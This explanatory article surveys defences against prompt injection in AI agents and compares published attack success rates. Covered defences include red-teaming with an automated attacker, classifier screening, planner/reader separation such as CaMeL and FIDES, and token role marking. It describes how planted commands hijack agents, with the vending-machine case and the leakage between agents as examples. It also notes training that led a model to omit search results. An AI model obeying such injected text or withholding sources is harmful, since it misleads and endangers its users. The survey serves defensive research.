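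In a copy of an earlier public red-teaming contest (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The contest result seems to conflict with Anthropic's November 2025 remark about its own work that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, though both may have been right when they were written.

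Training against such an attacker seems to have helped. An early version of GPT-Red manipulated models with text that imitated their own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its series. Ye and colleagues had also used imitated reasoning, and traced its success to models confusing who is speaking. OpenAI's result suggests that training can greatly reduce the damage from this confusion. It doesn't show whether training removed the confusion or only taught the model to recognise one way of exploiting it.

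That distinction affects how well the improvement carries over to new attacks. OpenAI tested on environments that it had kept out of the training, but training on more attacks may not help by itself. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain many copies of the same attack. OpenAI's scheme depends on GPT-Red finding attacks that differ from one another.

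Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, planting commands in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. A model can overgeneralize from this training. Anthropic thinks such training probably explains why an early version of Opus 4.5 did not mention some of its search results. OpenAI says that its own evaluations found no loss of normal capabilities in GPT-5.6 and no increase in needless refusals.

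### Screening what the model reads

A developer can also try to catch the command before the model acts on it. One way is to use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case passages with and without a command meant for the model. Anthropic runs classifiers over all the untrusted content that Claude reads in its browser extension. They look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and when they flag something, the software changes how Claude proceeds.

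The quality of the screening makes a large difference. In Anthropic's browser test, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the first set of safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set that had a better classifier and better instructions. Anthropic said that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate pages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate passages and the system retrieves ten passages per question, about 10% of questions would lose at least one good source (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%). An article about prompt injection that quotes an attack could easily be wrongly flagged. A developer can reduce the problem by warning the model about a flagged passage instead of removing it, but the outcome then depends again on how the model responds.

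Screening is done by a separate program, so an attacker has to get past both it and the model. How much protection this adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In coding tests, the probes cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, so about a third of the attacks that would have worked still did. For Claude Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, about 30% still worked in coding tests and 72% in tests where the model operated a computer through its screen. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the probes made almost no difference in coding tests (0.45% against 0.41%).

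### The rates that developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates with their new models. They run some of the tests themselves, and others come from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan holds public contests in which people attack AI agents, then reuses the attacks that worked on several models.

Two sets of figures in the table below appeared in the press as well as in system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives results for its successor, Opus 4.6, from February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship model of September 2026 and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. For OpenAI's own test, the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, calculated from the share OpenAI reports as resisted. The Opus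 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, which means it reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | Not specified | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | Improved set | 1.4% of attacks encountered | Anthropic |
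| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 / 200 | None | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Yes | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | None | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | None | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios | Anthropic |
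| Opus 5 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | None | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | None | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | Average per query | Not specified | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect test | Average per query | Not specified | 0.21% | OpenAI |
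| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Not specified | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Yes | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The best evidence for the developers' view comes from comparing successive models on the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out about two months apart, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 5.5% to 2.0% over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. It fell from 7.03% to 0.56% of attempts in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate on OpenAI's indirect test fell by a factor of about 18. These are large improvements, and neither company has announced a new kind of model to achieve them.

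Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* went further. It opened with the zero from the browser test, but later explained that this result holds only in auto mode.

Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. These safeguards seem to be the main reason for the zero. Opus 4.8 failed almost a third of the time without safeguards, but with auto mode on it let through only one attempt in 1,290. Anthropic gave no results for the probes alone, so we can't tell how much screening pages and blocking actions each contributed. The true rate could also be above zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attacks could work in 2.3% of all such scenarios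 and there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing none succeed.

Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had earlier resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. The attacks may have improved or the model may have become worse at resisting them, but either way the earlier result was a poor predictor of the next model's resistance.

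A model that resists manipulation on one surface (the setting in which it works, such as a browser or a code editor) may also be much more vulnerable on another. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% over 15 attempts. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, eight times the rate for Opus 5.

### Which figures can be compared

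The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra come from different collections of attacks, so they do not show that Claude is four times as hard to hijack. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate over 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Safeguards also differed, since Anthropic tested Claude without any and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with them on.

The comparison within Anthropic's card is fairer because every model faced the same 1,130 attacks. Opus 5 did best, and the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%. But Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection. Anthropic also says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model had been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks.

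The 63% for Opus 4.5 can't be directly compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because it comes from an older benchmark with different attacks and is based on 100 attempts instead of 15. One version of the older benchmark contains only indirect prompt injections, and the other adds attacks by the user, which succeed more often. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from. If they come from the second, they include attacks that a web page couldn't carry out.

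Attacks through documents can succeed far more often than attacks by users. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. On OpenAI's indirect test, the one relevant to retrieval, it failed 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) drew attention to the same gap. A company that advertises 99.9% resistance or more may be quoting the direct figure. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a short news item, reports OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If these figures are correct, GPT-6 Sol fails on indirect attacks more than ten times as often as Astra.

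The table also reports success rates for the same runs both by attempt and by scenario. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) were breached at least once in 200 attempts. The per-attempt rate may matter more to an operator who expects to notice and block a persistent attacker, while the per-scenario rate is more relevant to one whose attackers can try again unobserved.

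In May 2026, at the time of Opus 4.8, some companies had published few injection test results to compare. VentureBeat counted tests on four surfaces in Anthropic's system card and on one in OpenAI's. The OpenAI test used known attacks and gave a single score. Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published a good deal more.

None of these percentages is the chance that a real user gets attacked successfully, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's numbers, and the same applies to Anthropic's. Most web pages contain no attack, so the real rate is far below the tested one. Anthropic adds that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try as often as the rules allow. In the coding test, however, the attacker developed its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5, and someone who practised on Opus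 5 itself might do better. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, the same attacker the company used in training, so Astra's 0.21% may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red's style. Independent tests by attackers who adapt to a particular defence are a harder check on both companies' claims.

### Hijacked actions or steered answers

Almost all these tests measure whether an attacker can hijack an agent's actions. Gray Swan's newer benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent leaks private data, destroys data, compromises a system or makes an unintended payment. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injection achieved the attacker's goal. OpenAI's indirect test measures whether a command in outside content redirects the agent beyond what the user requested. Gray Swan's older benchmark is somewhat broader, since it also covers commands that introduce a competing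 objective or elicit prohibited text.

The seller's hidden line about Filter B is also a command, so a model trained to ignore commands in web pages will probably ignore it more often. But the published rates don't directly apply to this case. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because doing so is plainly wrong, even if it has mistaken the command for the user's. Recommending one water filter over another is a normal thing for an assistant to do, so the model doesn't have that reason to refuse. The second layer of auto mode doesn't help either, since it blocks only dangerous actions.

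None of the tests covers the false article about Filter C, and a classifier trained to find commands isn't designed to flag it. Training on planted commands doesn't help either, since researchers must know which instruction doesn't belong to build each example. To build similar examples for planted claims, they would need to know which statements in the passages are false.

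## The view that limits around the model are enough

Engineers who have to build with an unreliable part usually limit the harm it can do. For an assistant, this means using ordinary software to control what the model may do, even after a page has manipulated the model. The software applies fixed rules, which an attacker can't change by writing persuasive text. On this view, a developer can use a model that is easily manipulated, as long as the attacker's commands it follows have no harmful effect.

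David C of the NCSC recommends this approach. He tells developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools, and to limit those tools with safeguards that are not language models. He also wants them to log tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and a run of failed calls may reveal one early. He thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

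### Least privilege

Least privilege is the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. David C relays a version for language models from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger send email from an employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. According to The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

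Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a looser rule, which it credits to Tim Kellogg. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. An assistant that reads both the web and the user's mailbox already has the first two, so it must not be able to change anything or send data out.

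That is harder than it sounds, even for an assistant that only answers questions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that an answer can contain a link or an image whose web address includes private data. The data leaves when the user clicks the link or when the software loads the image.

### Separating the planner from the reader

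Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. But they think developers can secure agents built for particular tasks if untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action after an agent has read it. Their paper describes six designs that enforce this to different degrees.

The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Such an agent is immune to commands in documents, but it can't summarise a web page. A more permissive design has the model list its tool calls before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then write one email. A command hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another email, though it can change the text of the planned one.

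In April 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible arrangement, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Its output goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving its contents. Ordinary software fills them in when the tool runs.

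This protects the plan but leaves the contents of the variables open to attack. Suppose the user wants to send a file to a colleague whose address is in meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The file would then go to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan is still correct.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds protection for those contents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the kind of program CaMeL runs, one that finds Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

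The privileged model first uses the user's request and descriptions of the tools to write a short program in a restricted form of Python. In this example, the program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the second step, it gives the channel's messages to the quarantined model and stores the answer. The privileged model doesn't receive the messages or the address.

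The interpreter also gives every value a record, called its capabilities, of where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values is also subject to the records of those values. Bob's address therefore carries a record that it came from the chat channel, where anyone on the team could have written it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the requested action, its inputs and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy might block messages to any address taken from untrusted text, and another might block emails that would send private data to someone without permission to read it.

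An attacker who posts in the channel can still corrupt the address, but cannot add a step to the program, however they word the post. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). It resembles the protection that a parameterised query provides, and it works with existing models. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. If the user asks the assistant to email a supplier whenever a page reports a product recall, a page with a false report can trigger the email.

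### Test results with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging application Slack. It includes 97 ordinary tasks and attackers' commands placed in the data that the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure on this benchmark than marking untrusted text or removing unneeded tools, with a comparatively modest reduction in completed tasks.

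They then tested CaMeL with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration. They switched all policies off, so the results reflect only the effect of separating the planner from the reader.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
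| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks in the middle column succeeded because one agent's data became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this happens among three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contains a planted command to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both handle the data safely. But the coordinator then puts the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the outside address.

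Their remedy splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so text from a database or web page can be passed only as a variable, which the receiving agent's planner never reads.

Claude Fable 5 had little room to improve with CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 had none, since it resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against added steps doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so it doesn't have to be inferred from a success rate.

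### FIDES and its labels

Researchers at Microsoft took a somewhat different route with FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Its planner doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. It can choose each action after seeing some earlier results, while the software tracks two labels on all data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, it also combines their labels:

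- the result is trusted only if both x and y are trusted;
- readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Policies use these labels. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to leave through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everybody on that channel is permitted to read the data. A developer can make these rules more specific, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

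Without further measures, a single web page in the context would make every later action untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables hidden from the planner. If the planner needs information from them, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the reply. For example, it can limit the reply to yes or no when checking whether an email asks for a meeting. The email's author might cause a wrong answer, but can't fit a new command into it.

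Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. Hiding the data was therefore not enough, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

The zero depends on two decisions by the researchers. They labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a developer has to guess which fields attackers will use. They also corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, excluding all three successes that AgentDojo had counted against FIDES with its policies on. Their reasons for such corrections include that the policies had blocked the attack, that the policies permit the action, and that the attack was "text-to-text", meaning it altered text without changing the agent's actions or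 leaking data.

The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends out directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an assistant visits a certain website only when the user's mailbox contains a medical letter, the visit can reveal to the site's owner that the user has such a letter. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out most useful work.

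### The water filter again

For the question about lead, a privileged model might write this program:

```
pages  = search_web("household water filter that removes lead")
answer = ask_quarantined_model("Which filter should I buy?", pages)
show(answer)
```

The assistant writes the program before the search, so the hidden line on the seller's page can't add a purchase or make the assistant open the user's mailbox. If the user had asked for a filter to fit the tap listed in an old order confirmation, the program would have to give the quarantined model that email too, and the answer could then leak private data through a link. A policy on links and images can stop that.

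But the quarantined model still writes the recommendation after reading all ten pages. It recommends Filter B if it follows the seller's hidden instruction, or Filter C if it relies on the false article. In both cases the program runs exactly as planned, and the privileged model can't catch the mistake because it never receives the answer.

CaMeL's designers know about this kind of attack. Three of them, Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr, also co-wrote the design-patterns paper, which uses CaMeL as its example of an agent that writes a program first. They and their co-authors say there that an injection in the calendar can still alter the content of the email to the user's boss. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the value of a variable as the one thing an injection can change once it has reached the quarantined model. That risk may be tolerable when an agent sends a schedule to a known recipient,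 but when an assistant only answers questions, that value is its whole output.

Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential in their main design, so their policies check only tool calls. They acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and suggest requiring trusted inputs if that matters. On the web, this stricter rule would block every answer based on a page the developer had not already decided to trust.

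Beurer-Kellner and colleagues come closer to a remedy in a case study of an assistant that summarises product reviews. They have a separate model read each review and fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A program then adds up the results and lists the best products. A command in one review can't affect how the assistant reads the others. A reviewer can still use a command to make the product look good in every category, but a favourable review could do the same.

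In the water filter example, each of ten isolated models could record which filter its page covers and whether the page reports a laboratory test for lead. The seller's hidden line could then at most produce a false entry for Filter B, just as an openly false claim on the page would. The false article about Filter C would produce a false entry without any command. Whether either entry changed the recommendation would depend on how the program weighed the pages against one another. The user would also lose any information that didn't fit the form, such as a warning that a filter works only below a certain water pressure.

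### What the limits cost

The clearest cost is in tasks that the assistant no longer completes. Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o finished when nobody was attacking it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
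| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, eight percentage points more than an ordinary agent under the same policies. Costa and colleagues emphasise that gain, and it is the right comparison for a developer who has already decided to enforce the policies. For a developer whose agent currently runs without any policies, switching to FIDES would lower the completion rate from 84% to 50%.

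Better models reduce the loss. In the travel environment, FIDES's score rose from 41% to 68% when o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, replaced GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar trend for CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Adding CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

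Some of the loss will remain no matter how good the models become, because some users want the assistant to follow instructions in a document. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, and FIDES deliberately blocks most of the resulting actions. For an agent that has to follow external documentation, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature from its publisher could justify looser rules. Someone would still have to decide whose signature to accept.

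Web research often runs into a milder form of this problem. A page about lead filters may mention a certification body the user has never heard of, and a good assistant would look it up next. A program written before the first search can allow for a second one, with search terms supplied by the quarantined model, but its author has to foresee the need. If an assistant can change direction freely after each page, those pages have more influence over what it does.

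These designs also take more time and computation. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. In FIDES, each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. CaMeL can also waste work because it checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action, which may come after a long analysis. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the program before it runs. It maps the program's possible steps and tests rules on every path, such as a rule that no message goes to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The map includes some paths that could never occur, so the check may reject safe programs.

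Somebody also has to write the policies and label the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, since the planner must write code for results it won't see. If the labels spread too readily, nearly all data ends up with every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. Developers can ask the user to approve doubtful actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe ones. In a related design, unprivileged agents pass on only data of fixed types. Red Hat considers this design hard to adopt widely because developers must build it into each application separately.

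Assistants that remember things between conversations need additional safeguards. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the assistant saves a sentence from a poisoned page to its memory, it may retrieve that sentence a week later with no record that a stranger wrote it. *MemLineage* proposes storing the label with the memory under a cryptographic signature, so that any change to it can be detected. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach of planning first to agents that persist between requests. With a lasting label, the assistant could tell that its information about Filter C came from an unknown website, but not whether the information was true.

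## The view that the model itself must be redesigned

CaMeL and FIDES use software outside the model to track where text came from, so the quarantined model may still obey the hidden line about Filter B. Some researchers therefore want to track this inside the network, by marking every token with its role.

*ASIDE* argues that a model should receive each token's role from the first layer onward instead of inferring it from context. The theorem of Pant and colleagues also would not apply to a model built this way.

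The designs that change the network belong to the middle grade of novelty, but in most of them the researchers only add a small component to a finished model and train it a little further. They don't claim that this is enough by itself, and *ASIDE* suggests combining its method with CaMeL or FIDES.

### Adding a role to every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, took their idea from BERT, an older Google model that added a vector to each token to show which of two text segments it belonged to. They use four roles: the developer's instructions, the user's message, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each role and adds it to every token with that role:

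input vector = E(token) + S(role).

The word "recommend" then enters the network as one vector in the user's question and as a different one on the seller's page. A delimiter, by contrast, marks only the edges of a passage, and Wu and colleagues expect its signal to fade over a long text. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the four role vectors add 16,384 parameters to about eight billion.

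They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions and tried four kinds of fixed injection. On average, 49.4% of the attacks succeeded with delimiters alone and 33.7% when role vectors were added. When the training data also included attacks, the rates for familiar attacks were below 1% with or without role vectors. For attacks with a new layout, role vectors lowered the rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

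The role vectors didn't always help by themselves. In a wider test with 17 attacks, a model trained without attack examples resisted about a quarter of them whether or not it had role vectors. It resisted half of them only when it had both role vectors and delimiters.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite an injection to try to get it past the model. Against Llama 3 8B trained on ordinary conversations, this succeeded 60.1% of the time without role vectors and 42.8% with them. Against a version trained on attacks, the rates were 34.6% and 30.3%, so role vectors added little to the protection that training already gave. Users who optimised their prompts to get harmful answers almost always succeeded.

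One possible weakness is that the mark is added only at the network's input, and each of a transformer's dozens of layers then changes every token's vector. *ASIDE* trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of a model with role vectors. The classifiers were perfect at the start, but in later layers they did only about as well as on an ordinary model.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a role vector again at every layer:

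x′ = x + Sⱼ(role),

where x is a token's vector on entering layer j and Sⱼ is that layer's own table of role vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B with three roles, this adds about 406,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters against attackers who had a copy of the model. Such an attacker can calculate how each change to the planted text would affect the output and search for text that works. These attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier ways of marking roles, and the researchers report no significant loss of ordinary ability.

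### Rotating the data

ASIDE rotates a vector instead of adding to it. Take a token whose vector has only two entries, (3, 1). If the token is part of an instruction, the model uses that vector. If it is part of the data, the model first turns the vector by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁), so (3, 1) → (−1, 3).

The new vector is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real vectors have thousands of entries, which ASIDE rotates in pairs. The rotation is fixed, so the model has no new numbers to learn. The author of a web page can't prevent the rotation, because the software rotates the vectors for everything on the page.

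The researchers applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. On Zverev and colleagues' test of instruction–data separation, the modified models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than ordinary versions of the same models. The modified Qwen3 8B, for example, scored 71.4%, compared with 45.3% for the ordinary version.

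Resistance to indirect injections also improved, though unevenly. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of commands hidden in emails, web pages and other text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a second benchmark, which uses the same four kinds of attack as Wu and colleagues. On the second benchmark, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

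*ASIDE* describes the effect on ordinary ability as minor, except in Mistral 7B. That model carried out 25.3% of the instructions in the separation test's data set, down from 45.0%, although its score on another measure of answer quality rose slightly. The share of instructions carried out also fell for Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.3% to 63.0%, but rose for Qwen3 8B.

In the first layers of ASIDE models, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens without error. By Pant and colleagues' reasoning, an ideal guesser could then be certain where those tokens came from. Yet the models still obeyed many planted commands. Besides having a reliable mark of origin, a model must therefore learn not to act on commands in text marked as data.

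The mark does make the model less likely to obey injected text. When the researchers gave the injected words the unrotated vectors that instructions get, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often. But all the attacks in the paper were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well ASIDE would resist an attacker who knew about the rotation and tried to work around it.

### Closing some of the paths

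Another approach restricts which parts of the network can read untrusted text. Attention takes place in many parallel units called heads, which seem to do different jobs, such as copying earlier text or helping the model follow instructions. A developer could block the instruction-following heads from reading web pages and leave the others unrestricted.

Language models already contain a barrier like this. During training, an attention mask stops each position from using the words that come after it. The mask adds minus infinity to the scores of those words, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. The same operation could hide a web page from selected attention heads.

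Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, use a softer version. Their software sorts tokens into trusted text, untrusted text and the template tokens that structure a conversation. Each head then learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each combination of reader and source:

weight ∝ exp(score) × gate.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's question and the seller's hidden line. A gate of 1 for the question and 0.1 for the line cuts the line's share from 50% to 9%. Another head can keep its gate open and read the page in full. Because a learned gate never closes completely, this design reduces untrusted text's influence on a head but doesn't eliminate it.

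Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates for Llama 3.3 70B, which consist of 46,080 numbers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used the SecAlign recipe, so SecAlign itself is a good comparison. It has the same training goal but instead adjusts 349 million numbers in the model.

Their main test used an adaptive attacker, a language model trained by trial and error to write injections that work on a particular target. Shilov and colleagues trained several such attackers and tried each one on every version of the model. The table shows the best result any attacker achieved, along with scores on two ordinary tests, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For both tests, the prompt included worked examples.

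| Model | Defence | Highest attack success | MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | GSM8K, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 97% | 68.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign | 85% | 59.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gates | 10% | 67.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99% | 56.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 82% | 16.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gates | 1% | 54.8% | 93.2% |

This is the strongest evidence here that changing the network can achieve what the same training alone does not. The gated GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did better than OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, against which the best result was 36%. None of the benchmark's original attacks worked on GPT-OSS-20B even without a defence, which also shows how little fixed attacks can reveal.

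The 10% may still be too low. The attacker trained on the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from and ended up weaker than the attacker trained on the SecAlign version. A better method of learning from near misses might produce a stronger attacker.

Shilov and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model's internal numbers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol refine an existing attack over 50 rounds to target the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The resulting attack succeeded in half the test cases after about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case on one benchmark and 3 × 10¹⁶ on another, roughly three times what it needed against the undefended model. A modern data-centre chip performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even the higher figure takes only minutes. The gates slow this kind of attack, but not enough to stop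 anyone who has a copy of the model.

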